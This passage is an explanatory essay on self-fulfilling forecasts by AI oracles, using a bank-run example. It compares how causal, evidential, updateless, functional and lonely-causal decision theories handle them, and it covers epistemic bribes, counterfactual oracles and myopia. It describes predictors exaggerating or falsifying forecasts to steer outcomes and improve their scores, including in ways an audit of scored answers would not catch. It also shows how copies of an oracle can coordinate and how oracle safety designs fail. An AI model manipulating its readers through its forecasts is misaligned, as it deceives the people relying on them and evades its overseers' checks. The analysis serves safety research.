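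An oracle can also make this bargain with itself across different days. Hudson and Treutlein argue that a myopic oracle, which cares only about the score of its present prediction, can still have a reason to help its past and future answers if it reasons evidentially, but not if it reasons causally. If its answers to other questions affect how predictable today's outcome is, an evidential oracle may accept a slightly worse answer today, because doing so is evidence that its answers on other days make today's outcome easier to predict. Hudson and Treutlein think this is especially likely if the oracle expects more questions before today's outcome is known. They also expect evidential oracles to be better than causal ones at slow, subtle manipulation.

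### One policy for every question

An updateless reasoner also seals 100% in the twin case. It differs from an evidential reasoner when observations matter, because it uses its original beliefs to choose a policy covering every question it might face, instead of updating first and then choosing a report. Little has been published on updateless predictors specifically, so the following example is invented.

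A fair coin decides which of two questions a program must answer. If it lands heads, the program is asked whether event A will happen, and A has a 50% chance whatever the program reports. If it lands tails, the program is asked whether event B will happen. An analyst has studied the program's code and worked out what it would have reported about A. If that report is 80% or more, the analyst makes sure that B happens. Otherwise, a second fair coin decides whether B happens. The program knows all of this.

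| Policy | Score after heads | Score after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 50% about A and 50% about B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Report 80% about A and 100% about B | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

If the coin lands heads, causal and evidential reasoners both report 50%, because B is no longer at stake and reporting 80% for an even chance would lose 2 × 0.3², or 0.18. An updateless reasoner reports 80%. Before the toss, the reasoner could expect this policy to lose 0.18 after heads and gain 0.5 after tails, and it follows the policy even after the coin lands heads. This case has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, a well-known puzzle in which updateless reasoners pay a stranger $1,000. The stranger says that he tossed a coin and it came up heads, and he asks for the money. Had it come up tails, he would have given them $1,000,000 if he predicted that they would pay after heads.

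The result holds for a range of numbers. An updateless reasoner reports 80% as long as the original chance of heads was below about 74%. With a fair coin, it reports 80% as long as the analyst works out its report correctly more than 68% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, it would still meet the analyst's condition if the threshold were as high as 93%.

However, the theories disagree only if the program is sure that the coin landed heads. Suppose that after tails, instead of studying the code, the analyst runs a copy of the program and asks it about A. A program facing that question can't tell whether it is the original after heads or the copy after tails. If it finds these equally likely and cares about the original's score, a causal reasoner also reports 80%, because doing so lowers that score by 0.18 if it is the original, but causes B and raises the score by 0.5 if it is the copy.

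For people who rely on the forecast, the updateless answer is worse than ordinary steering in one respect, because the motive for the false report is harder to find. After heads, the report doesn't change the probability of A or anything the readers could observe. It only gives them a number that is wrong by 30 percentage points. They could check that no forecast influences A, that the program has no twin and that the scoring rule is strictly proper, and conclude that the program had every reason to be honest. To find the motive, they would have to consider the question the program would have been asked after tails.

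An updateless predictor may also steer the outcome without making any false report that counts towards its score. In the bank example, suppose the newspaper tells each copy of the program whether its forecast is sealed or published, and scores only the sealed one. The copies now have different inputs, so an updateless policy can have them report different numbers. The published copy announces 100%, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6%. The sealed copy reports 94.6%, so an audit of the scored forecasts would find no error. The expected score is 0.898, slightly better than the 0.892 for reporting 100% in both.

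### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. FDT treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and recommends the output that would have the best results if every computation of that function returned it. In the twin case, both copies compute the same function, so an FDT reasoner seals 100%. In the two-question example, the analyst has worked out what the function returns for question A, and an FDT reasoner reports 80% after heads. The 80% follows from the standard formula, which uses the observation to identify the output being chosen but doesn't update on the observation. A version that first updated on heads would report 50%.

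FDT differs from EDT when two forecasts match without any shared computation. Suppose depositors read a newspaper columnist who has never heard of the program, but whose forecasts tend to match the program's. If some correlation remains after accounting for everything the program knows about itself, an evidential reasoner will exaggerate its forecast because of that correlation. An FDT reasoner treats the columnist's forecast as fixed, as a causal reasoner would, because the columnist isn't computing the same function as the program.

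FDT has difficulty saying which predictors compute the same function. Two programs with different code may return the same forecast for every question anyone has asked, or for all but a few. Even for exact copies, an FDT reasoner has to suppose that a function returns 100% when it actually returns 90%, which means supposing that a mathematical fact were different, as with the altered digit of pi. There is no agreed general account of what else would then be true. An evidential reasoner needs only probabilities, but it has to find them for reports it is nearly certain not to make.

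FDT and UDT can also differ if an FDT reasoner chooses one output at a time. In the example of the two labelled copies, suppose the published copy expects the sealed one to report about 8%. The published copy then does best by keeping the chance of a run as low as possible, so it announces about 1%, which makes the chance about 8%. The sealed copy's report is accurate, and changing either output alone would not improve the score. The pair scores 0.851, well below the 0.898 it could get by causing a run, but that would require changing both outputs at once. An updateless reasoner compares whole policies, so it finds the higher-scoring one and the bank probably fails. Some versions of FDT also choose whole policies and would do the same.

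## May a belief be chosen for its consequences?

A forecasting program aims at accuracy because somebody scores it. Some philosophers hold that accuracy is the goal of human belief too, whether or not anyone scores it. According to this view, called accuracy-first epistemology, your credences (degrees of belief) are better the closer they are to the truth, and the rules of rational belief bind you because following them is a good way to become accurate. These philosophers derive the rules from decision theory, with accuracy as the only payoff, and call the approach epistemic decision theory. They often measure inaccuracy by squared error, so their ideal believer has the same goal as the newspaper's forecasting system.

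Early work in the field assumed that the truth of a proposition doesn't depend on your credence in it. Hilary Greaves dropped this assumption in her 2013 paper *Epistemic Decision Theory*. In her examples, a single person faces the newspaper's problem when deciding what to believe.

### Leap, Promotion and Imps

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, work through three of her cases. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. His chance of making it equals his credence that he will. In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she seems unsure of herself. She is hopeless at acting, so if her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. The table gives the expected quadratic score for each credence.

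| Credence | Chance in Leap | Score in Leap | Chance in Promotion | Score in Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 100% | −1 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.68 | 80% | −0.04 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.68 | 20% | −0.04 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 0% | −1 |

In Leap, any credence x matches the chance it produces and has an expected score of 1 − 2x(1 − x). Bob's expected score is highest if he is certain, whether of landing safely or of falling. Greaves felt torn about this case. Certainty will match the outcome perfectly, but any other credence will still match Bob's chances, which is normally all one can ask of a belief. Promotion is easier because 50% is the only credence that matches the chance it produces, and it also has the highest expected score.

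In Imps, Emily is looking at a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child on the grass is x, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − x/2 of coming out. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and the best credence she can have about each is 50%. If she can somehow convince herself that there is no child on the grass, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of this in advance.

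Suppose she always matches her credence about each summerhouse child to the resulting chance. Her expected squared error, added up over all eleven children, is then

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

This is 2.5 if Emily believes that the child she sees is there, and 1, the lowest possible value, if she is certain that the child is not. Greaves calls the offer an epistemic bribe. By this measure, taking the bribe improves Emily's accuracy whenever the summerhouse holds more than four children. Under the logarithmic rule, she would receive an infinite penalty for being certain of a falsehood, but she would still do best to lower her credence in the visible child to about 6%. Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, there is a possible case in which taking a bribe improves accuracy.

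Emily should deny the child on the grass under both evidential and causal theories, because her credence causes the other children to come out. Requiring a ratifiable choice, one that still looks best once she is sure of making it, doesn't change this, since denying the child would still cause the most accuracy. The theories give different answers only if the dependence isn't causal. Suppose the children decided yesterday, after a reliable forecaster told them what credence Emily would have today. An evidential reasoner still denies the child on the grass, because her denial is evidence that the other ten are coming. A causal reasoner believes the child is there, since she can no longer affect the others, and ratifiability then requires her to have a credence of 50% that each of them will come.

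Greaves devised her own epistemic Newcomb problem and found that a variant of the causal theory handled most of her cases well. But none of the theories gave the intuitive answer to Imps, and she took this as evidence that rational belief, as we ordinarily understand it, isn't about getting the best results. Moral theories that derive what is right from what is good often justify implausible trade-offs, and Berker (2013) argues in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* that theories of belief built the same way do too.

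### Beliefs that fit the world

Konek and Levinstein agree that taking the bribe would make Emily more accurate, but still think it would be irrational. They start from an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and crossing out "butter" wouldn't correct it. If the detective writes down "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the record. Desires are like the list, because we act to make the world match them, whereas beliefs are like the record and have to match the world.

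Konek and Levinstein therefore separate the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it. They judge the act by its effects and the state by how well it matches the world, however the world came to be that way. Reading your sister's diary or building a particle collider might make you more accurate, but leaving the diary unread doesn't make your beliefs irrational. If God's belief that there is light causes there to be light, the belief is valuable because it is then true, and the fact that it made itself true adds nothing to its value as a belief.

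To judge a state, you compare it with other states while holding the world fixed, including any effects your credence has already had. Suppose Emily has accepted the bribe. On her evidence, the child is there and the other ten are certain to come out. A credence of 100% about all eleven would therefore have an error of 0, while hers has an error of 1. She can't move to that state, because believing in the child would cut the others' chances to one half. But she ought to regard it as more accurate than her own, so she is irrational on Konek and Levinstein's account.

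A credence passes their test if, given the chances that hold when you have it, no other credence would be more accurate. This is the same condition as performative stability, so in the bank example only the three fixed points pass.

| | Leap | Promotion | Imps | Imps with a forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential theory | 0% or 100% | 50% | Deny the child | Deny the child |
| Causal theory with ratifiability | 0% or 100% | 50% | Deny the child | Believe your eyes |
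| Konek and Levinstein's test | Any credence | 50% | Believe your eyes | Believe your eyes |

The test needs an extra assumption to give these results. Under a strictly proper rule, anyone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any others. Once Emily has taken the bribe, she is sure that there is no child on the grass and that ten are coming out, so by her own credences she is perfectly accurate. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle, Deference to Chance. If she knows the chances, she must use them to estimate how accurate a set of credences is, even where her own credences disagree with them. They concede that the principle isn't fully general, because one could design a case in which the bribe is for false beliefs about the chances themselves. Their verdict on Imps therefore depends on what Emily's evidence supports as well as on accuracy.

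James Joyce, who also defends accuracy-first epistemology, discussed such trade-offs in a 2018 essay on accuracy and ratification. He too denies that his theory justifies them, because it treats credences as the basis for a person's estimates, not as results for her to bring about.

One objection is that the test doesn't guide action. Konek and Levinstein mostly accept this. You can use the test to recognize when you have ended up in a bad state, but it guides action only in the loose sense that you can avoid acts that would lead to one. A more serious objection, which they credit to Jennifer Carr, is that rules of belief were supposed to be good means to accuracy, and here Emily has to give up accuracy to follow them. They reply that you could make sure your partner gets the birthday present she wants by buying socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want socks. This would probably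 produce a better match than trying to work out what she already wants, but only trying to work that out is a way of giving good presents. Similarly, they say, the rules of belief are means only to accuracy achieved by fitting credences to the world. Someone who thinks accuracy is valuable however one gets it has no reason to accept this restriction.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Pursuing accuracy can lead to strange credences even when the world doesn't react to them. Michael Caie showed this in a 2013 paper, *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence*, using propositions about the believer's own credences. Let S be the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below 50%". S is true if your credence in it is 49% and false if your credence is 50%. We can measure your inaccuracy by adding up the squared errors of your credences in S and in its negation.

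| Credence in S | Credence in not-S | Is S true? | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 51% | Yes | 0.520 |
| 50% | 50% | No | 0.500 |
| 49% | 0% | Yes | 0.260 |
| 50% | 100% | No | 0.250 |

The laws of probability require your credences in S and its negation to add up to 100%, and the lowest error you can then achieve is 0.5. The lowest possible error comes from a credence of 50% in S and 100% in its negation, which add up to 150%. This result is awkward for accuracy-first epistemology, because its proponents had used accuracy to explain why credences should obey the laws of probability.

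A newspaper could face the same problem. In the earlier example, the government guarantees deposits if the newspaper announces a 50% or higher chance of a run. Suppose the newspaper must also announce the chance of no run, and the government looks only at the announced chance of a run. A system that minimizes total squared error will announce a 50% chance of a run, to trigger the guarantee, and a 95% chance of no run, which is the true chance.

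No credence in S passes Konek and Levinstein's test. If yours is below 50%, you ought to prefer 100%, and otherwise you ought to prefer 0%. They accept this result, which they blame on the world rather than the theory, because they think practical rationality can also be impossible to satisfy. For example, two buttons might pay money into Betsy's account in amounts that depend on her preferences. If she prefers one button, the other pays twice as much, and if she has no preference, one pays $10 and the other nothing. In each case she ought to prefer the button that pays more, which is never the one she prefers.

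In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie is less sure than Greaves that such cases refute the view that credences should be chosen for their results. He lists three unwelcome consequences of the view: bribes, incoherent credences, and violations of conditionalization, the standard rule for updating on evidence. But a simple and principled theory that gives the right answer in most central cases may justify rejecting a few intuitions, as defenders of consequentialism say in ethics. Perhaps the odd cases are surprising discoveries about rationality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* mentions a related idea in the philosophy of science, that science as a whole might do well even if individual scientists are irrational.

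Caie has a different objection. To calculate how accurate you would be if you adopted a credence, you need a view about every way your accuracy might depend on adopting it. If you lack the concepts to consider some of those ways, and haven't ruled them out, your expected accuracy is undefined. He argues that the theory must then permit all your options, forbid them all or give no verdict on any. He thinks this happens in a great many cases where some credences are obviously more reasonable than others. Konek and Levinstein's test requires less information, because it uses only the chances that go with the credence you actually have.

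### Does an oracle believe its answers or announce them?

Bob can't separate his credence from its effects, because his confidence itself helps him jump. Depositors react only to what the newspaper prints, so its system can believe one thing and announce another. When the system announces a 100% chance of a run, it has already calculated that the chance will be 94.6%. If that calculation is the system's belief, the belief fits the world perfectly. The announcement is an act, and Konek and Levinstein judge acts by their effects, so their argument doesn't rule out exaggeration by an oracle.

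Ruling out the exaggeration requires a further rule that the oracle must announce what it believes. Together, the two rules leave only the fixed points, the forecasts that Oesterheld and colleagues call honest. A system could follow the rule about belief, which concerns rationality, while breaking the rule about announcements, which concerns honesty, or the reverse.

Whether an oracle has beliefs apart from its announcements depends on its design. In one design, part of the program estimates the chance of a run and another part decides which number to print, so the program can have an accurate estimate and print a false one. In another, the program prints whatever it estimates, so its estimate affects the bank as directly as Bob's confidence affects his jump, and is right only at a fixed point. If this second program settled on 100% because that scored best, even though 100% was not a fixed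 point, it would, like Emily, have adopted a belief that its own evidence contradicts.

The scoring rule doesn't distinguish between these designs, because it scores only the printed number. An auditor would have to look inside the program, and might not find anything that clearly counted as its belief.

Announcements are also easier than beliefs to treat as acts, because people mostly can't adopt credences at will. Konek and Levinstein add that "the act of adopting a credence" may not even describe a single act. Suppose Emily has two mental switches that produce the same credence, but the summerhouse children respond to only one of them. The theory would then have to recommend a switch rather than a credence. A printed forecast mostly avoids this difficulty, since depositors see the number but not how the program arrived at it.

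### FixDT: acting by believing

Konek and Levinstein allow Bob any credence about his jump. He presumably wants to reach the other side, and since every belief would be equally well supported, it would be odd if this had no bearing on what he should believe. *FixDT* (Demski, 2023) describes a decision theory that lets Bob's wishes settle what he should believe. The name is short for "fixed-point decision theory" and comes from Scott Garrabrant, whom Demski credits first for the ideas. Demski's example is the railway platform in the Harry Potter books, which you can reach only if you believe that you can walk through a wall. He suggests that you should believe this if you want to catch the train.

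A FixDT agent starts with a function that takes any probability distribution it might adopt and returns the distribution that would then be correct, as f does for the bank. An ordinary agent's prior is the special case in which the function returns the same distribution whatever the agent believes. A FixDT agent considers only fixed points, which are distributions that would be correct if adopted, and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. Demski requires the function to be continuous, which guarantees that a fixed point exists. He acknowledges that the correct distribution can jump as the adopted one changes, as it does with sentence S, and treats continuity as a limit on how precisely the agent knows itself.

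In Leap, Bob should therefore believe that he will certainly make it. Alice must still believe 50%, and Emily must still believe what she sees, because neither has another fixed point to choose. If the newspaper's system has the goal of keeping the bank from failing, it announces 10%. If it had somehow come to have the opposite goal, it would announce 90% and be just as honest.

Demski then considers whether all action could work this way. Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to the robot's probability that the motor will turn on, so that high confidence starts it and low confidence stops it. "The motor will run" and "the motor won't run" are then both self-fulfilling, and the robot acts by choosing which to believe. It doesn't need a separate list of actions, since an action is just a part of the world that responds to its beliefs. A general's decision about where to station troops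 would work the same way, because the troops go where he expects them to. Two agents could even cooperate this way if each believed that the other's probability of cooperating was tied to its own.

### Can an agent learn which beliefs fulfil themselves?

Demski thinks this picture fails once the agent has to learn what it controls. The agent sees outcomes but never their probabilities, so it can test a hypothesis only by checking whether the hypothesis moved its forecast towards the actual outcome or away from it.

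Suppose the newspaper's system divides its weight between the true response function f and the false hypothesis that the chance of a run will be halfway between the announced number and 90%. If the false hypothesis has more than about 16% of the weight, the mixture has only one fixed point, at 90%. The system announces 90%, and runs happen 90% of the time. Both hypotheses imply that rate, so the false one keeps its weight however much data the system collects, and the system never gets evidence that announcing 10% would also have been accurate.

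Demski's sketch gives more reason for hope about attractive fixed points, which nearby forecasts move towards, like the bank's 10% and 90%. Near such a point, hypotheses that push towards it tend to do well. He stresses that he is giving reasons for pessimism, not an impossibility proof. He also stresses that being limited to attractive fixed points could be very disappointing, since they may be terrible while other fixed points are wonderful.

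A commenter on the post doesn't see why this limit is so bad, but points out that the post never specifies how the agent would choose over many rounds, which any proof about learning would need. The commenter sketches a version in which an agent watches two switches, one controlled by its beliefs and one that behaves like a fair coin, without knowing which is which. Suppose a 60% belief that the controllable switch will go up makes it go up 79% of the time, and stronger beliefs have stronger effects, so that certainty either way is an attractive fixed point. As records accumulate, one switch follows the agent's beliefs while the other looks random, so the agent puts increasing weight on the right hypothesis and gains control. If the response is weak, so that a 60% belief makes the switch go up only 50.4% of the time, beliefs drift towards 50%. The mixture then has a single fixed point, so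 the agent has nothing to choose.

Engineers could try to make the good outcomes attractive. Demski considers a motor that shifts the agent's probabilities towards success before acting on them. But to bring more good outcomes within reach this way, engineers have to build more information about which outcomes are good into the motor. In the end they might as well have the motor choose the best action given the agent's beliefs, which is ordinary decision theory again.

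He also considers shifting the forecasts themselves, with an example close to the newspaper's. A television network forecasts the number of bank runs each week, and there are always about 5% more than it forecasts. Its reporters honestly correct for the shortfall, but the higher forecast leads to more runs. If each forecast repeats the previous week's count, the number of runs doubles in about 14 weeks. The executives then tell reporters to cut every honest forecast by 10%. If viewers take the new numbers at face value, each week's forecast is 0.9 × 1.05, or 94.5%, of the last one, and the number of runs falls.

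Demski has two objections to this remedy. The network is no longer reporting its real probabilities, so it has given up the accuracy that made them worth reporting. And once viewers notice the bias, they can correct for it before deciding whether to withdraw their money, so bank runs start to increase again.

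## Can a predictor be made to ignore the effects of its answers?

If a predictor chose the self-fulfilling forecast that was best for people, someone would have to specify what is good, a task that oracles had seemed to avoid. Hudson and Treutlein therefore look for a predictor that doesn't compare possible outcomes. They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every connection, causal or not, between its prediction and the world it is predicting. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, and under that assumption only one prediction can be right.

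In the bank example, a system that ignores its own forecast needs some other input for f. Its designers might choose a blank space in the newspaper, another system's forecast, or a guess about what the system usually says. If they put in a forecast x, the system announces f(x). Depositors read that number, and the true chance becomes f(f(x)). The two numbers agree only if f(x) is a fixed point. A consequence-blind predictor will therefore usually be wrong about the bank, although it hasn't chosen its error to produce any effect.

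### Lonely causal decision theory

Hudson and Treutlein claim that consequence-blindness is equivalent to following a "lonely" version of CDT. Causal reasoning makes the oracle ignore its non-causal links to the world, and loneliness makes it ignore its influence on other agents. Hudson and Treutlein argue that a prediction can affect the world only through other agents.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposed the theory as a way to remove an AI system's reasons for deceiving people. A lonely causal reasoner starts with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and labels mark agents' decisions. It traces every path from its own decision to another agent's decision, or to a later decision of its own, and cuts the last arrow on each path. It then chooses as an ordinary causal reasoner would, using the altered diagram.

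In the causal diagram for the public case, one arrow runs from the forecast to the depositors' decisions, and another from those decisions to the run. The reasoner removes the first arrow from its model. The modelled depositors still need a forecast to react to, so the reasoner averages their reactions over a fixed prior on its own possible forecasts. If the prior is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average chance of a run is 48.85%, which the reasoner announces. Once depositors read that forecast, the true chance is 46.2%.

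An ordinary causal reasoner in the twin case can start from the same number, but it keeps revising until it reaches 10%. The lonely reasoner stops after one step, provided its prior is fixed. In a comment on the post, Koen Holtman notes that it leaves open whether the prior may take earlier events into account. This matters for the bank because a system that learned from its own record would expect to say 48.85% again the next day, so it would announce 46.2% instead, then 42.9% the day after, and its forecasts would fall towards 10% over the following weeks.

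The theory also depends on which parts of the model are labelled as agents. Shimi and Hubinger concede that all its guarantees disappear if the model represents a person as a collection of parts, none of which is labelled as an agent. Holtman adds that in a model produced by machine learning, one variable might stand for both the conveyor belts in a room and the people in it. Software also reads forecasts. Suppose half of the response to the forecast comes from depositors and half from programs that withdraw money by formula, and both have the same response function. If the model doesn't label the programs as agents, the lonely reasoner sees the half of its influence that passes through them and uses it. With the even prior and the quadratic rule, it announces about 22%, although it expects a 33% chance of a run. The true chance is 17%. So the equivalence with consequence-blindness holds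 only if the model labels every reader of the forecast as an agent. Shimi and Hubinger suggest teaching the system to apply the label as people do, since people tend to apply it too broadly.

The other drawback is that the reasoner plans with a model it knows to be wrong. It may understand that depositors read the newspaper, but it ignores this when deciding what to answer. Shimi and Hubinger admit that such a system couldn't even ask someone to open a door, because it would expect the request to have no effect. A lonely predictor also needs an automatic scorer, because if a person reads its answer and awards the score, it expects the answer not to affect the score and has no reason to prefer one answer to another.

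Shimi and Hubinger considered a more drastic version that also cuts the arrows between other agents, but rejected it because it couldn't model agents interacting. That version would be useless for this bank, where depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to.

### Scoring only the hidden answers

The counterfactual oracle design changes when the oracle is scored, which removes its incentive to steer. Holtman observes that a counterfactual oracle cuts the first link between an answer and human decisions, while lonely CDT cuts the last. Under the design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), the newspaper would proceed as follows.

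1. It asks for the chance of a run, and the oracle produces an answer.
2. A random device then decides whether to hide the answer, which it does with a small probability, such as 1 in 100.
3. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system records it, waits to see what happens to the bank, and pays the oracle by a strictly proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise, the newspaper gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then does it print the answer.

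Let E be the event that the device hides the answer. The reward for announcing p is S(p, outcome) if E happens and 0 if the answer is printed, whatever its effect on the bank. The expected reward is therefore the probability of E times the expected score given E. Given E, nobody has read the answer, so the chance of a run doesn't depend on it. The usual guarantee for proper scoring rules then applies again, and the best report is the probability of a run given E.

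Suppose the chance of a run is 30% when depositors find a blank space instead of a forecast. The oracle reports 30%, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.58 if the device hides it. A report of 100% would have an expected score of −0.4 if hidden, and if printed it would cause a panic but earn no reward. So when the device doesn't hide the report, the newspaper prints 30%, and the chance of a run is then 24.6%.

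The device has to act after the oracle has answered. If the oracle already had the information that the newspaper would print its answer, every answer would earn zero, and the reward would not favor a good one. Paul Christiano, in a passage quoted in the discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, describes another advantage of the random choice: any question might be scored, so the scored questions can't differ systematically from the rest.

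Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's answer stayed hidden, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. When people saw the answer, the profit was 70% of the hidden figure plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network learned only from hidden answers, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For that company, only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true, and nothing in the training pushed the network towards it. The experiment is better evidence of the design's inaccuracy on published predictions than of its safety, because the network received only a company's label and couldn't have reasoned about its readers anyway.

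The design also has practical drawbacks. A daily newspaper that hid one forecast in a hundred would score only three or four a year, and its readers would get no forecast on those days. The automatic system must also be able to check the hidden answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useless unless someone will test the treatment even when the answer is hidden.

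### When the wrong world is the useful one

Heitzig objects that anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader now believes, the oracle has described the wrong world. Armstrong accepts something close to this in *Contest*, a forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. He writes that the answer might not mean anything real to us, because it is about a world we don't live in.

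Whether this matters depends on the question. In the example of the government guarantee, the chance of a run without a forecast is 70%. A counterfactual oracle announces 70%, which is high enough to trigger the guarantee, and the chance drops to 5%. The forecast is now wrong by 65 percentage points, but it has worked as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), by Holtman, defends the design on the grounds that people who ask about future risks want answers that help prevent the predicted outcome. But a depositor deciding whether to leave her money in the bank needs to know the chance of a run after the announcement, which is 5%.

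Holtman also proposes a variant in which the oracle plans with a model where nobody reads its answer, while in reality the newspaper prints every answer. Readers get every forecast, but the newspaper loses the random sample of hidden answers that it could have used to check the oracle's model of a world without forecasts.

### Three reasoners and a second forecast

With one oracle and one question, all three decision theories recommend reporting 30%. A causal reasoner reports 30% because its report can't change the outcome in the only cases that earn a score. An evidential reasoner does the same because the device chose at random and no other forecast depends on the same reasoning, so its report provides no relevant evidence. An updateless reasoner also reports 30%, since it has only one question to consider. The design therefore removes the incentive that makes all three announce 100% in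 the public case.

This agreement ends as soon as depositors can read a related forecast. Suppose that whenever the device hides the oracle's answer, the editor asks a second copy the same question under the same rules. If the second copy answers s, the chance of a run given that the first answer is hidden is

0.99 × f(s) + 0.01 × 30%.

A causal oracle takes s as given. If it starts by assuming 30%, it calculates 24.7%. Its copy would have done the same, so it keeps revising until it settles at about 10.3%. An evidential or updateless oracle treats s as changing with its own report, and reports 100%.

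| | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One oracle, asked once | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A copy answers when the first answer is hidden | 10.3% | 100% | 100% |

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle for this reason. The first oracle predicts what happens if its own answer is hidden, but the newspaper wants to know what happens if both answers are hidden. Operators may break this rule unknowingly by rephrasing a question they have already asked.

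Careful operators can still face the same problem if another organisation has an oracle. If two newspapers run identical counterfactual oracles and depositors read whichever forecasts appear, the arithmetic above applies to both, because when one paper hides its forecast, the other almost always prints one. Causal oracles can have this problem even if their programs differ, because, as Hudson and Treutlein argue, two oracles that take each other's answers into account can settle only at a fixed point. The design then no longer protects the bank from self-fulfilling forecasts, even if neither oracle is trying to cause one. Evidential oracles could also make the deliberate bargains that Armstrong described.

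### Other ways to fill the gap

An oracle could instead predict a world in which it doesn't exist. But people in that world would still want an answer, so they might build another oracle. Hudson and Treutlein note that the first oracle would then have to predict its successor's answer, which would depend on the answer of a further successor, and so on. A similar problem arises when other oracles already exist. A lone oracle that predicts a world without itself announces 30%. If there are two, each predicts a world with only the other and announces 24.6%. With three, each announces 19.5%, and with four, 15.5%. As the number of oracles grows, their answers approach the fixed point at 10%, even though each oracle is describing a world without itself.

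The repair is to imagine a world where nobody can build oracles. Hudson and Treutlein think such a world might still contain useful research on AI safety, but would be a poor guide to policies for delaying advanced AI. It is also unclear which predictors this world should exclude, since trading programs make predictions and people start asset bubbles without any technical help. If it leaves out credit ratings and bank analysts, its depositors may behave nothing like real ones. Hiding some of a predictor's answers also wouldn't train it to predict such a world, because oracles are still possible when an answer is hidden.

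A more modest approach replaces the oracle's answer with that of a much simpler system, such as one that always says 50%. The oracle then predicts what would happen if depositors read "50%". This avoids a chain of oracles and keeps the imagined world close to ours, but the prediction leaves out the effect of depositors reading the oracle's real forecast instead of the simple one.

The last device is a predictor with no model of itself. Such an oracle believes it is describing the real world and doesn't know that anyone will see its answers. Hudson and Treutlein distinguish it from an oracle that knows it exists but aims to describe a different world. They compare the latter to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman, who knows the question is about fiction but may still choose her answer to impress her friends. The oracle with no model of itself has no such motive, so they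 consider it safer, but it is much harder to build. Its designers would have to find and remove the part of the system that represents the system itself, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it couldn't work out its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". A system that didn't know this fact would be bad at forecasting anything that involves software.

If the designers remove less, they may get the oracle described earlier. It models the machine it runs on without identifying that machine as itself, and it outputs whichever fixed point it happens to find.

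| What the predictor puts in place of its own forecast | Announced chance | True chance once announced |
|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 30% | 24.6% |
| An average over its possible forecasts | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| A simple system that says 50% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| A simple system that says 80% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| A machine it doesn't recognise as itself | 10%, 60% or 90% | The same |

Whoever specifies the simple replacement has a great deal of power, because by choosing a number between 0% and 100% they can make the oracle announce almost anything from 8% to 95%. Hudson and Treutlein see a danger if the oracle can influence the choice, but think that specifying a particular simple system could be quite easy. A designer who knew nothing about the bank could not misuse the choice, though 50% and 80% would still lead to very different futures for the depositors.

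### Why myopia is a separate requirement

Even a counterfactual oracle has an incentive to steer events if its objective includes more than one score. Suppose a run would close the bank, and the newspaper will later ask more questions about the bank. Each question has a 30% chance of a "yes" if the bank is still open, and a certain answer if it has closed. An honest report therefore scores an average of 0.58 on each question if the bank survives and 1 if it fails. The newspaper hides one answer in a hundred, as before.

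An oracle that cares about its total score will exaggerate its first forecast. The exaggeration lowers its score if the device hides that forecast, but if the newspaper prints it, a run becomes more likely and the later questions become easier. The best first report is about 42% instead of 30% with one later question, and about 91% with ten. This reasoning is entirely causal and involves no twin. The scoring method removes the incentive to affect the question being scored, but not the incentive to affect other questions.

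A myopic predictor, which cares only about the score of its present prediction, would still report 30%. Armstrong calls his designs episodic for a similar reason. In *Contest*, each oracle answers and receives its reward within a single episode, and has no motive beyond it. "Myopic" also has other, related meanings. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, calls an agent time-limited myopic if it gives no weight to future rewards. If such an agent's task is to imitate someone, it will never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier.

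If an oracle isn't myopic, details of the scoring rule that make no difference to a single forecast can become important. For a yes-or-no question, an honest forecaster's expected quadratic score is always at least 0.5, while the expected logarithmic score is never above zero. An oracle that adds up quadratic scores therefore gains from being asked more questions, and one that adds up logarithmic scores gains from being asked fewer. Hudson and Treutlein point out more generally that maximising total accuracy favours a rapid stream of easy questions, while minimising total inaccuracy favours preventing questions altogether. They also distinguish an oracle that optimises a forecast only when making it from one that keeps trying to improve the forecast's score afterwards. Suppose the second kind predicts on Monday that there will be a bank run, and someone asks it about the bank's reserves on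 Wednesday. It then has an incentive to give an answer that will start the run.

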